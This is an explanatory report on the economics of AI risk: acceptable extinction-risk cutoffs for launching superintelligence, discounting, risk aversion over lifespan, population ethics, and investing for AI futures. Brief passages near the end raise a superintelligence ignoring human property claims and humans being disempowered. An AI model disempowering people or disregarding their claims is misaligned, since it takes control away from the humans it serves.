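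Assuming a constant death rate also makes the gamble look better than it is. The assumption implies that without AI, many people would die soon and others would live far beyond 40 more years, when discounting has removed much of the value. A woman certain to live exactly 40 more years would value them at about 23 present years instead of 18, and her cutoff for 1,400 years would be 28 percent rather than 44. Most 40-year-olds have prospects closer to hers than to those in the formula, because few people die in middle age and hardly anyone lives past 110.

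If AI doubled the quality of life as well, the cutoff at 3 percent would rise from 44 to 72 percent. Wealth alone couldn't double the quality of life for someone with γ = 2, so the improvement would have to come from better health or from other things that models of consumption leave out.

### Gambling with years of life

Few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them immediately on tails. Bostrom thinks they might still refuse if heads also brought $10,000 or an extra year of life. The basic flip leaves their expected number of remaining years unchanged, so the standard model without pure time preference implies that it is a fair bet and that even a tiny bonus should persuade everyone to accept.

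People may refuse because they discount the extra years, which would come last. But a person who doesn't discount her later years may still not want to risk the ones she can reasonably count on. The curvature γ doesn't describe this reluctance either, since it concerns consumption within a year, not the number of years lived.

Bommier and Villeneuve (2008), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life*, trace the problem to the practice of adding up the utilities of separate years. This makes another year equally valuable whether a person's life so far has been good or bad. They compare it to assuming that an extra dollar is worth the same to rich and poor, and quote the philosopher John Broome, who in 1993 called the implied neutrality about risk "surely implausible". In their alternative, the utility of a whole life is

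U = (1 − e^(−kS))/k

Here S is the sum of the utilities of a life's years, and k is the degree of risk aversion over length of life. As k approaches zero, the formula becomes ordinary addition. They tested both models against evidence on the extra pay that workers of different ages require for dangerous jobs. The standard model couldn't fit the evidence, while theirs fitted it well and implied that governments put too little weight on protecting the young.

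*Evidence on individual preferences for longevity risk* finds that roughly three-quarters of Americans surveyed were not neutral about gambles over length of life. This counts against the standard model, although the three-quarters includes people who like such gambles as well as people who avoid them. Bommier, Harenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Recursive Preferences, the Value of Life, and Household Finance*, find that aversion to these gambles reduces purchases of annuities, which pay an income for as long as the buyer lives. It also reduces saving, because somebody who saves and then dies early has given up consumption for nothing.

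Bostrom includes a milder form of risk aversion in his later models. He gives a life of x years a utility of x^(1−a)/(1−a), where a is the curvature for life-years. He sets a at 0.26, near the middle of a range of 0.15 to 0.35 from health economics. This number can't be compared with a γ of 2 for consumption. If a were 1 or more, immediate death would be infinitely bad and nobody would accept any risk of it.

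The table shows how much the choice between the two curves matters. It leaves out discounting and treats lifespans as certain. To make the comparison fair, the last row sets k so that both curves give the same result for a bet on doubling 40 years of life.

| How added years count | Double 40 years to 80 | 40 years to 1,400 | Life that never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 50% | 97% | any risk below 100% |
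| Bostrom's curve, a = 0.26 | 40% | 93% | any risk below 100% |
| Bommier and Villeneuve's curve | 40% | 67% | 67% |

With either curve, a person would refuse the coin flip but take the bet if the chance of death were below 40 percent. For a life of 1,400 years, she would accept a 93 percent risk of death under one curve but no more than 67 percent under the other. The second curve has a ceiling, like the one that γ above 1 puts on the utility of consumption. Added years avoid the diminishing returns of consumption, but they may have diminishing returns of their own. Bostrom reports that curves of his type usually fit people's answers about lifespan better. But nobody has lived 1,400 years, so those answers can't show which curve fits lives that long.

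### Would AI lengthen life that much?

Bostrom expects superintelligence to produce cures for all diseases and therapies that reverse ageing, and his models assume it does so whenever the launch goes well. Amodei's prediction that AI could cure most major diseases within ten years implies a much smaller gain in lifespan. In Scott, Ellison and Sinclair's model, adult death rates double about every seven years. A medicine that halved the risk of death at every age would therefore give people the death rates of someone seven years younger, adding only about seven years to life. Cutting the risk by three-quarters would add about 14 years, and cutting it by nine-tenths about 24.

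Curing most major diseases would therefore bring people somewhere near Bostrom's 20-year case, which he suggests might occur if ageing itself remained untreated. The cutoff in that case is one third without discounting and 15 percent at a 3 percent discount rate. Halving mortality doubles lifespan in Jones's model only because the model's death rate doesn't rise with age. For a 40-year-old American, halving mortality at every age would raise remaining life expectancy from 39.5 years to about 46, which would justify a risk of up to 15 percent even without discounting. AI would have to slow ageing drastically, or stop it, before anyone could expect to live for centuries. Scott and colleagues cite a related warning by Jay Olshansky and Bruce Carnes, who study ageing, that each extra year of life expectancy requires a larger proportional cut in mortality at older ages than the year before it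 did.

Progress against ageing is also slow to verify. Scott and colleagues considered metformin, a diabetes drug that some researchers hope will protect against several diseases of old age. They estimated, using results from older men with diabetes, that treatment starting at age 75 would add about three years to life expectancy. But they cautioned in 2021 that large trials still had to confirm the effect, and that it might be much smaller in people without diabetes.

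Researchers can see directly whether a drug lengthens human life only by following people until many of them die. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* proposes a quicker way to choose between candidates such as metformin and rapamycin. Healthy middle-aged volunteers would take a drug for a year, and researchers would look for changes in their blood like those in mice given drugs that lengthen life. A good result would justify only a longer trial. AI might find better candidates in months, but testing them would still take time. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce mortality quickly, because new medicines have to pass extensive trials and then reach patients around the world.

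No treatment has ever stopped ageing in people, so we have no past successes from which to estimate the odds that AI will do it. We can still calculate how much the odds matter. Suppose that, if everyone survives the launch, AI has a 20 percent chance of ending ageing, and otherwise people keep their present 40 years. Life expectancy after a safe launch would be 0.2 × 1,400 + 0.8 × 40, or 312 years, and the risk cutoff would fall from 97 to 87 percent. The table adds discounting and a possible 20-year wait for treatment, during which people keep dying at today's rate.

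| Prospects after a safe launch | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing certainly ends, at once | 97% | 61% | 44% |
| Ageing certainly ends, after 20 years | 95% | 41% | 21% |
| 20% chance, at once | 87% | 24% | 14% |
| 20% chance, after 20 years | 80% | 12% | 5% |

Without discounting, 1,400 years of life is worth so much that even a small chance of it, decades away, largely determines how much extinction risk is acceptable. At a 3 percent discount rate, the same low odds and delay reduce the acceptable risk from 44 percent to 5 percent. In Jones's model with γ = 2, where AI also raises growth to 10 percent, the acceptable risk falls from 29 percent to 11 percent when the chance that AI halves mortality is 20 percent instead of certain.

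These figures assume that people would never cure ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that a cure could come from ordinary medical research or from AI systems built for narrower purposes. If the chance of ending ageing at once were 10 percent without superintelligence and 20 percent with it, the cutoff would fall from 87 to 44 percent with no discounting, and from 14 to 7 percent at a 3 percent discount rate.

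## How extinction differs from many separate deaths

Jones points out at the end of his working paper that all of these cutoffs treat extinction as a very large number of individual deaths. In his models, a 10 percent chance that everybody dies counts the same as the certain loss of 10 percent of the population. He accepts that many people feel the two differ, and says this feeling could lead to lower cutoffs.

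The equivalence holds for a person who cares only about her own years of life. If a disease will kill one person in ten at random, her chance of dying is 10 percent, the same as if an AI catastrophe had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. She should therefore pay the same to avoid either danger.

Now suppose she has two children. Her love for them doesn't settle which risk is worse. The disease would kill all three of them with a probability of one in 1,000, and the catastrophe with a probability of one in ten. On average, 2.7 of them survive in both cases, so a mother who simply adds up her family's expected years is still indifferent. If she cares most that someone in the family survives, she should fear the catastrophe more. But the chance that everyone survives is only 73 percent with the disease, against 90 percent with the catastrophe, so a mother who most dreads burying a child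 might fear the disease more.

Extinction also prevents all later births. In Jones's richer model, a 10 percent chance of extinction still has the same expected loss as a disaster that kills a tenth of the population, because the birth rate per person is constant and the disaster would therefore make every later generation a tenth smaller.

Real populations can recover after a disaster. Suppose the number of births stays the same, so that the population eventually returns to its old size. With a death rate m and pure time preference ρ, each death removes 1/(ρ + m) discounted years of life, while extinction removes 1/ρ for every person now alive. Extinction is then 1 + m/ρ times as bad as the same number of separate deaths. If m is 1 percent, this factor is 2 when ρ is 1 percent and 11 when ρ is 0.1 percent.

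### Children as a hedge

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, ask how the two kinds of death affect people's patience. In their model, people of all ages have the same yearly probability m of dying from individual causes, and humanity has a yearly probability M of extinction. People discount the future only because of these two risks, and how much they discount it depends on whose utility they care about.

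A selfish person benefits from next year's consumption only if she survives both dangers. The probability that she does is (1 − m)(1 − M), so her discount rate is about m + M.

The head of a dynasty, or family line, cares about her descendants' consumption as much as her own. With a birth rate b and a death rate m, the family changes size by a factor of (1 + b)(1 − m) each year for as long as humanity survives, so her discount rate is about m + M − b. When births replace deaths, only the extinction risk M is left. Children protect her plans against her own death, because if she saves for a year she doesn't live to see, her heirs spend the money and she values that just as highly. No number of children protects her plans against extinction, which kills the heirs too. The protection against her own death is complete only because the model assumes families too large to die out by chance, which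 a couple with one child can't count on.

A utilitarian planner can add up the utility of everyone alive at each date (total utilitarianism) or take the average (average utilitarianism). The total planner's discount rate is M minus the rate of population growth. The average planner's rate is M regardless of population growth, so she is less patient than the total planner when the population grows and more patient when it shrinks.

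Growiec and Prettner also take the perspective of the "selfish gene", the biologist Richard Dawkins's phrase for the idea that evolution favours whatever spreads genes. They argue that a death removes a whole genome, whereas a child carries only about half of a parent's. They represent this by raising the birth factor 1 + b to a power α below 1. With a constant population, the discount rate from this perspective is about M + (1 − α)m, so individual death still causes some impatience.

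The rates below use their formulas with m = 2 percent and M = 0.5 percent. Their paper doesn't give a value for α, so this report uses one half.

| Whose utility counts | Constant population | Growing 0.3% a year | Shrinking 0.3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish individual | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Dynasty or total planner | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Average planner | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| "Selfish gene" | 1.5% | 1.35% | 1.65% |

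The last row is doubtful. In a stable population each person has two children on average, because every child has two parents. Each child inherits half of each parent's genome, so apart from mutation the expected number of copies of any gene stays constant, and a gene would be as well hedged as a dynasty.

### Does admitting the danger weaken the motive to prevent it?

In every row, an extra percentage point of extinction hazard adds a full point to the discount rate. Growiec and Prettner derive their paradox from this result: people who acknowledge the danger become more impatient, which gives them less reason to invest in preventing it. Someone who cares about her descendants should react more strongly to bad news about humanity's prospects than to equally bad news about her own health. They suggest that this impatience helps explain why societies spend so little on preventing climate change,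 pandemics and AI disasters.

If extinction is likely, there is good reason to avoid ordinary investments that take a long time to pay off, such as planting a slow-growing forest. Giving less weight to the future for this reason also affects saving and interest rates. But preventive measures reduce the risk of extinction, so they can become more valuable as that risk grows.

We can test the paradox by imagining a planner who faces a constant population and a yearly extinction hazard M, and who has a pure time preference of 1 percent. She values humanity's future at 1/(0.01 + M) years of the whole population's present wellbeing. The table uses this formula to give the value of five possible achievements in the same unit.

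| Achievement | M = 0.1% | M = 1% | M = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a separate, one-off 1% risk | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Lower M by 0.1 points forever | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0.08 |
| Halve M for one year | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Halve M forever | 4.3 | 16.7 | 7.6 |
| Remove M forever | 9.1 | 50 | 90.9 |

The first two rows support the paradox. Preventing one disaster achieves little if another will probably follow soon. But removing the hazard is worth ten times as much at 10 percent as at 0.1 percent, and halving it for a single year also becomes more valuable as the hazard rises. The value of halving it forever increases until the hazard reaches about 1.4 percent, then declines. Someone who thinks the hazard is zero has no motive to reduce it, so learning of the danger can only strengthen her motive.

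Growiec and Prettner allow for one exception. If people believe an intervention will lower the risk, they can approve it and revise their estimate of M downwards. This exception covers most of the cases that matter, since people pay for prevention only if they think it might work. The paradox still holds for background risk, which spending does not reduce. Suppose an engineering project could avert a disaster due in fifty years. With a background hazard of 1 percent a year, there is only a 61 percent chance that anyone will still be alive to benefit.

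Background risk matters much less when it comes only once than when it recurs every year. Jones divides AI risk into a part that spending can remove and a part that it can't. In his baseline the total risk is 1 percent, and unlimited spending would remove half of it. The other half barely weakens the case for spending, because a world that avoids the preventable danger still has a 99.5 percent chance of surviving the rest. An unavoidable one-off risk of 10 percent would reduce the value of preventing a separate danger by a tenth, while an unavoidable risk of 10 percent every year would reduce it by about nine-tenths. Someone who thinks humanity will be fairly safe if it survives the arrival of advanced AI therefore has little reason to be discouraged by the size of the danger.

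The paradox also seems too weak to explain past neglect. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which people discounted the future by about 33 percent a year on average, and note that macroeconomic models typically use about 5 percent. Adding 0.5 percent a year for extinction risk would lower the value of a benefit twenty years away by only about a tenth. Their other explanation, that people dismiss dangers that have never happened, requires no change in patience and fits the neglect better.

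### Counting people who do not yet exist

Extinction would also prevent future people from living, and how much worse it is than eight billion separate deaths depends on how much that adds to the loss. The eight billion people alive today have about 320 billion years of life left, assuming an average of 40 years each. If the population stayed at its present size and the risk of extinction were 0.1 percent a year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average, and people would live a total of eight trillion years.

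On the total view, extinction would eliminate all eight trillion years of life. A person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever is chosen. On that view, extinction today would eliminate 320 billion years, since nobody else would ever exist to lose anything. The total view makes the loss 25 times as large. The two views differ even more over an otherwise harmless infection that made everyone permanently infertile. It would shorten no one's life, so a person-affecting sum of life-years would show no loss.

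Average utilitarianism, as Growiec and Prettner define it, counts each year of humanity's existence once, however many people are alive. Extinction would eliminate 1,000 such years. A disease that killed a tenth of the population would count as no loss if the survivors lived as well as before. This version makes extinction very bad by giving no weight to separate deaths, which few people would accept.

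Total utilitarianism also has the awkward implication that new people can make up for the danger to existing ones. If using AI raises population growth by n a year, the planner in Jones's year-by-year model should subtract n from the extinction hazard δ. At 10 percent economic growth and a 2 percent hazard, this planner would normally refuse to turn the AI on. If AI also added 1 percent a year to the population, the planner would act as though the hazard were 1 percent and, with log utility, run the AI for 40 years. The actual chance of extinction over those years would be 55 percent.

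A total utilitarian who maximises expected welfare would also accept a coin flip between extinction and slightly more than twice the present total welfare, and would accept the same bet again after every win. After ten flips, the chance that humanity had survived would be about 1 in 1,000.

### Longer lives and the distant future

In Jones's model, whether a planner who gives full weight to future generations should ever risk extinction depends on whether AI lengthens lives. The table adds two discount rates to his cases of infinite consumption with γ = 2. The rows for 1 and −0.45 percent are his results, and the others follow from his formula.

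| Pure time preference minus birth rate | Highest acceptable risk, same mortality | Highest acceptable risk, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 0 | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| −0.45% | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| −0.99% | 0.07% | any risk below 100% |

Without longer lives, the cutoff falls towards zero as the planner discounts the future less. Ordinary growth already brings people closer to the utility ceiling, so even with no discounting, reaching it early is worth only 50 in total, on a scale where a year at today's standard of living is worth 6. But the value of the future she would be risking grows without limit as she discounts it less.

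Longer lives reverse the result because every later generation benefits from them, and in this model they also make those generations larger. The −0.45 percent row could describe a planner who has no pure time preference and expects a birth rate of 0.45 percent. Without AI, a population with a death rate of 1 percent would shrink, and each person now alive would be followed by 0.8 later births. With half that death rate, the population would shrink much more slowly, and each person would be followed by nine later births. Each life would be twice as long, but the total number of years lived would be eleven times as large.

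In Jones's other example, doubling lifespans while the number of births stays fixed justifies an extinction risk of up to 50 percent. This example avoids endless population growth but still assumes that longer lives mean more people alive at once. With 100 million births a year, lifespans of 200 years instead of 100 would raise the population from 10 billion to 20 billion. If crowding or parents' choices kept the population at 10 billion, births would fall to 50 million a year, and half as many people would live twice as long. The number of years lived in each century would stay the same, so a total utilitarian would accept no risk of extinction for the longer lives. Growiec and Prettner's average planner would accept none even if the population doubled, because longer lives don't raise the average wellbeing of the people alive at any date.

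The jump above 90 percent also disappears in a later version of the model, in which Jones separates the rate at which individuals discount their own later years from the rate at which society discounts later generations. If individuals discount at 1 percent, the cutoff for doubling life expectancy is again 25 percent, and according to Jones it stays there even if the social discount rate falls to zero. As long as AI doesn't change the number of births, giving more weight to later generations increases their potential gains and losses in the same proportion. By the same formula, the cutoff would be 12.5 percent if individuals discounted at 3 percent, and 50 percent if they didn't discount.

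All of these results assume that people who refuse AI give up longer lives forever. Suppose instead that a safer method would double lifespans a century later, and that humanity could otherwise expect 10,000 more years of births. Even if the later method helped nobody alive today or born in the next century, those two centuries' worth of people would lose 100 years each, or only about 1 percent of the life at stake. A planner who doesn't discount the future should then accept an extinction risk of no more than about 1 percent to get the longer lives now.

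### What the sums leave out

Bostrom's comparison of 40 years with 1,400 takes a person-affecting view and counts only years of life, adjusted in some versions for their quality. But people also want their children to have lives of their own, and many want humanity to continue after them. Since these people already exist, frustrating their wishes would harm them, and a person-affecting view can count that harm. Bostrom suggests that concern for relatives has little overall effect on the best date for launching superintelligence, because old people who want their grandchildren to be safe may prefer to wait, while young people who want to save their parents may prefer to hurry. This argument doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died.

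We can add that wish to the calculation by treating humanity's survival as worth k extra years of a person's own life. If she values her remaining life at V₀ without AI and V₁ after a safe launch, the risk cutoff becomes 1 − (V₀ + k)/(V₁ + k). With k at 40 years, Bostrom's 97 percent falls only to 94 percent, because 1,400 years is still far more than V₀ + k. In his more modest case of 20 extra years, the cutoff falls from 33 to 20 percent. At a 3 percent discount rate, the 1,400-year life justifies a risk of 44 percent if she cares only about herself, but 28 percent if she values humanity's survival as much as the rest of her present life. Concern for posterity therefore affects the cutoff most when the gain in lifespan is small or heavily discounted. Nobody has measured k, and it must vary greatly between people.

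Defenders of person-affecting sums can reply that governments don't behave like total utilitarians. They spend far more on their present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste, they leave debts to later taxpayers, and their voters are having fewer children. But governments do plan to keep nuclear waste buried for hundreds of years, and a politician who learned that everyone had become infertile would not call it harmless. Governments may also spend little on the distant future because it is hard to predict, rather than because they are indifferent to the people in it.

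Public policy seems to give future people some weight, though much less than living people. Even a small weight matters when the future is long. With the eight trillion years of life in the example above, a government that valued a year of an unborn person's life at 4 percent of a year of a living person's would judge extinction about twice as bad as the separate deaths of everyone alive.

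## Which outcomes matter when choosing investments

An investor's choice between two funds depends on how much good an extra dollar would do her in each future where she could still spend it. Both funds would be useless to her after extinction, so how much worse extinction is than eight billion separate deaths doesn't affect her choice.

Suppose two funds cost the same today. In outcome s, which has probability p_s, one fund pays a_s dollars and the other pays b_s. If λ_s is the marginal utility of wealth in that outcome, moving a little money from the second fund to the first changes expected utility in proportion to

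Σ p_s · λ_s · (a_s − b_s)

The level of utility doesn't appear in this sum. A wonderful or terrible outcome affects the choice only if the funds pay different amounts in it and money is still useful there.

Extinction can still affect the choice indirectly, by making other outcomes less likely. If it lowers all their probabilities by the same proportion, the funds keep their ranking. If it mainly reduces the probability of outcomes in which AI succeeds, assets that pay off in those outcomes become less attractive. Extinction risk also matters more for assets that pay off later. With an extinction hazard of 1 percent a year, humanity has a 95 percent chance of surviving until a five-year bond matures, but only a 74 percent chance for a thirty-year bond.

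### One dollar in four futures

This example is invented, and its probabilities are not forecasts. An investor has γ = 2, a utility ceiling of 7, a pure time preference of 2 percent and a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. The value of her life is again flow utility divided by the sum of her discount and death rates. An ordinary life at today's average consumption therefore has a value of 6/0.045, or 133. If AI makes her ten times richer and raises her remaining life expectancy to 1,400 years, the value is 6.9/0.0207, or 333.

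| Outcome | Probability | Consumption | Value of remaining life | Share of expected lifetime value | Marginal utility | Share of a dollar's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 50% | 1 | 133 | 40.7% | 1 | 99.2% |
| Abundance | 20% | 10 | 153 | 18.7% | 0.01 | 0.4% |
| Abundance and a 1,400-year life | 20% | 10 | 333 | 40.6% | 0.01 | 0.4% |
| Extinction | 10% | none | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

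The long life adds as much to her expected welfare as ordinary life does, but it hardly affects what she should buy, because another dollar does her only a hundredth as much good when she consumes ten times as much as today. To be as attractive to her, a fund that paid out only in the two abundant futures would have to pay $125 for every dollar that a rival fund paid in ordinary life.

An investor can spend a dollar only once, even if she lives for 1,400 years. If she plans her spending well, the last dollar she spends this year does her as much good as one she keeps for later, so an extra dollar is worth u′(c) however long she lives.

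Living longer does make money more valuable to her if there is no abundance and her savings have to last longer. Suppose she lives entirely on an annuity and interest rates are 2 percent. A fairly priced annuity would pay her 4.5 percent of her savings each year if she had 40 years left, but only 2.1 percent if she had 1,400. Her consumption would fall by more than half, and each extra dollar would be worth 4.7 times as much to her.

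The 99 percent figure also depends on how rich AI makes her. If abundance only doubled her consumption, 83 percent of a dollar's value would come from ordinary life. With log utility and a tenfold increase in consumption, the share would be 93 percent.

### When AI takes the investor's income

In both abundant futures, the investor shares in the new wealth. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that AI halves her income while making other people rich, and that the chance of ordinary life falls to 40 percent. At half of today's average consumption, her marginal utility is 4. The new outcome therefore has a weight of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, the same as ordinary life.

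Her expected lifetime value falls by only 1.4 percent, because a year at half the average income still has a utility of 5. But her best investment may change. A fund that pays out whenever AI succeeds, whether or not she shares in the gains, now has to pay only as much as the fund that pays out in ordinary life, rather than 125 times as much.

Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, examines how this kind of insurance would affect share prices. In his model, a typical household can buy shares in public companies but not the private holdings of a separate group of AI owners. Each year there is a small probability of a singularity, here a sudden jump in productivity that raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the household's share of it. The household's consumption therefore falls by 25 percent. Chen sets γ at 4, so an extra dollar becomes 3.2 times as valuable to the household.

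AI companies initially pay 15 percent of all dividends. After a singularity they pay 32 percent of a larger total, so their dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by a fifth. The table shows his price-dividend ratios (share prices divided by yearly dividends).

| Yearly probability of a singularity | AI shares, no extinction risk | Other shares, no extinction risk | AI shares, one singularity in five kills everyone | Other shares, one singularity in five kills everyone |
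|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 12.0 |

At a probability of 0.5 percent, investors pay 40 percent more for a dollar of AI dividends than for a dollar of other dividends. Nearly all of this premium comes from the household's loss of income. If the household kept its share of consumption after a singularity, the model would give price-dividend ratios of about 9.3 for AI stocks and 9.1 for other stocks. Chen doesn't report these two figures, which are calculated from his equations.

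Extinction risk narrows the premium because AI shares are worth more than other shares only if the household survives to collect the larger dividends. If a singularity has a 0.5 percent chance of happening each year and one in five kills everyone, the yearly chance of a singularity in which AI shares pay off as insurance is 0.4 percent.

AI agents wrote everything after the paper's preface from Chen's outline, and he lists several of their errors and one of his own. The agents claim to prove that a household unable to insure itself may block AI development that would benefit society overall. Chen says the proposition is wrong as written and holds only without extinction risk. That part of the paper also leaves out the constant ū, so extinction counts as an improvement in the model. The omission doesn't affect the share prices, which depend only on marginal utility among survivors.

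Chen's figures are more useful for comparing AI shares with other shares than for explaining how expensive shares are in general. American shares have recently paid annual dividends of less than 2 percent of their price, so their price-dividend ratio is above 50. Chen notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015. He admits that faster earnings growth explains part of the difference and that the S&P 500 also contains many AI companies.

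Even if Chen is right, not every investor should buy AI shares, because the price already includes the value of the insurance. At his 0.5 percent probability, $100 of AI shares pays about $6.50 a year in dividends, compared with about $9 for $100 of other shares. Paying extra makes sense for people who would lose more than the typical household, such as a translator whose work AI could replace. An AI company employee who is paid partly in its shares may already have more of this insurance than she needs.

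Governments could provide the insurance instead. In one of Chen's examples, the economy grows tenfold but the household's consumption would halve without help. A 30 percent tax on the AI owners would leave the household with 3.5 times its earlier consumption, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the money. Someone who expects such a tax has much less reason to buy AI shares.

### Paying for a longer life

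The four-outcome example assumes that the 1,400-year life comes free with abundance. If treatment has a price, whether the investor gets it may depend on her savings. Treatment is worth 333 − 153, or 180, to her. Suppose she is just short of the price and another $40,000 of savings would cover the gap. At a 20 percent probability, the expected gain from that money is 36. In ordinary life, $40,000 is one year of average consumption and is worth about 1, or 0.5 after allowing for the probability. The long-life outcome now accounts for nearly 99 percent of the value of her extra savings, though it had almost no effect on her choice when treatment was free.

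This matters even if she doesn't know the price of treatment. If the extra $40,000 raises her chance of affording it by just 1.4 percentage points, the money is worth as much in the long-life outcome as in ordinary life.

By the same formula, she would cut her consumption from ten times today's average to about a quarter of that average in return for the longer life, so a company with a monopoly on the treatment could charge people most of what they have. Even a price she could certainly afford might affect her investments. If paying it left her with today's average consumption instead of ten times as much, the long-life outcome would account for 28 percent of a dollar's value.

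Treatment would probably be scarce and expensive at first, because companies have to run trials and build production capacity, and patents keep competitors out for years. Politics could make the scarcity last. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that states have treated their people well partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers, and that AI that replaces both would remove this motive. It also expresses doubt that rich countries would give generous support to foreigners. If this is right, access to treatment might depend heavily on a person's citizenship and savings.

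However, much of the cost of a new medicine comes from discovering and testing it, and a rich, automated economy should then be able to produce it cheaply. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a very small tax could give everyone alive an unimaginably high standard of living, as long as people still control the government. Ageing voters would have a strong reason to demand that the government pay for treatment.

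These considerations suggest that high prices would be temporary where voters keep their power. But even if treatment became free after 20 years, getting it immediately would still be worth 107 of the original 180 in the example, because the investor might die while she waits. The example's constant death rate overstates this danger for a healthy 55-year-old, who would probably survive the wait, and understates it for an 80-year-old.

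An investor who worries that treatment will be expensive would want assets that pay off if it is. Shares in companies likely to sell the treatment are an obvious candidate, since high prices would raise their profits when she needed the money. But she may struggle to identify those companies in advance, and some may not exist yet.

Money might also help someone survive a catastrophe, for instance by paying for a well-stocked shelter. This matters only in disasters short of extinction, since extinction leaves no survivors. Such disasters need their own row in the table, and the marginal utility of wealth in them could be very high.

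### Owning a share of the future

Even an investor who expects to be rich in any successful AI future may want to invest for it if her holdings at the start will determine her share of the economy for centuries. In *Machine intelligence and capital*, Christiano suggested that the distribution of resources soon after human-level AI may have very long-lasting consequences. He started from a model in which whoever controls resources today controls whatever those resources produce tomorrow. He called the model naive and inconsistent with the evidence so far, but thought there was a good chance that AI would change this.

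Trammell and Patel argue that if robots can do all the work, almost all income might go to the owners of capital. When capital needs workers to use it, adding more eventually helps little, as with a third hammer for a worker with two hands. So as the rich accumulate capital, its returns fall and wages rise. Robots that need no workers would remain useful however many there were, so returns would stay high. Ownership of capital is already very unequal. They report that in 2023 the richest 1 percent of American households owned 54 percent of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the bottom half owned 1 percent.

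*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds that money will buy results more easily. SpaceX overtook Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, even though Bezos had far more money than SpaceX for most of that period, because exceptional people are hard to find and hire. AI systems can be copied, so anyone who can pay for the computers could have a copy of the best AI engineer. People who start with little would then find it much harder to overtake the rich.

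Trammell and Patel advise people who want a significant share of this future to start early, save almost everything and try to get into private AI companies. They say people far from the top should take unusually large risks, although most of them will go bust. But this advice is for people who care about their place in the distribution, which Trammell and Patel distinguish from caring about how much money one has in absolute terms.

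The difference also affects how much risk a rich investor should take. They recommend something close to the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest this way will almost certainly own nearly everything in the long run. In the textbook model of portfolio choice, an investor with γ = 2 puts half the share of her wealth into risky assets that an investor with log utility would. She will probably end up with a much smaller share of the economy, even though she has invested correctly given her preferences.

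To see whether a lasting share should matter to her, suppose her consumption depends entirely on her savings, so doubling them doubles what she consumes for life. The table shows the expected gain in two of the example's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities of 50 and 20 percent.

| Preferences | Doubling consumption in ordinary life | Doubling consumption in an abundant 1,400-year life |
|---|---|---|
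| γ = 2, ρ = 2% | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| γ = 2, ρ = 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Log utility, ρ = 2% | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| Log utility, ρ = 0 | 14 | 194 |

With the original preferences, the long future still matters little, because even unlimited wealth throughout those 1,400 years would be worth less to her than being 10 percent richer in ordinary life. But if she doesn't discount the future, doubling her share is worth more in the long life than in ordinary life, and with log utility it is worth far more. So a lasting share can overturn the original result for patient investors.

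If thezvi and the people he loves could have a thousand times his present wealth and stop ageing, he says he would happily let others own galaxies. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* suggests that readers give up the dream of owning a bigger moon than everyone else and do some good now instead.

Others want a large share for reasons that the standard utility function leaves out. Great wealth can bring political power, which worries thezvi more than inequality itself. People may also care about their rank. A donor who wants to help as many people as possible may do nearly as much good with her second billion as with her first. Trammell and Patel expect slow-spending charitable trusts to own a growing share of the economy.

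### Would today's savings keep their value?

Some critics doubt that all income will go to capital. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) points out that labour's share of income could fall far without reaching zero. It would vanish only if machines could replace people perfectly in every task, or if returns on capital stayed above what savers demand no matter how much capital there was. He finds it plausible that capital's share could rise to 60 or 70 percent and stop there. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson expects people to keep preferring content made by humans, which would also leave some paid work.

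Rapid progress can make new capital valuable while reducing the value of existing capital. Albrecht argues that better AI makes last year's equipment obsolete, so investors will demand higher returns to cover the loss. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 percent of their value each year. To earn 5 percent a year after that loss, an owner would need the chips to bring in about 35 percent of their value.

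*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares today's investors to the landowning aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most capital and controlled politics, yet industrialists overtook them within a century or two. Growth came from factories and railways instead of farmland, and much of it went to new firms that could expand using their own profits. According to the essay, index funds probably would not protect today's investors, since these funds mainly hold established companies. Trammell and Patel describe a similar problem, which is that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

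A reader of the essay objects that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replies that most of the nobility has disappeared, so the families we can still observe are the successful ones. Neither gives figures for how the typical aristocratic fortune changed. Absolute wealth and share of the economy also need separate treatment, because a family that kept its estate but didn't invest in railways might have lost its influence and still lived comfortably for generations.

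The strongest doubts are about whether today's investors will keep their property. Trammell and Patel's forecast depends on courts respecting old claims, and thezvi points out that it also requires humans to remain the main owners of capital. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on legal title against a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. *On owning galaxies* likewise blames a lack of imagination for the belief that AI shares will one day buy moons and galaxies. *Keeping capital is the challenge* argues instead that capital probably matters more than before, but that today's holdings keep their value only if investors can still get reliable information.

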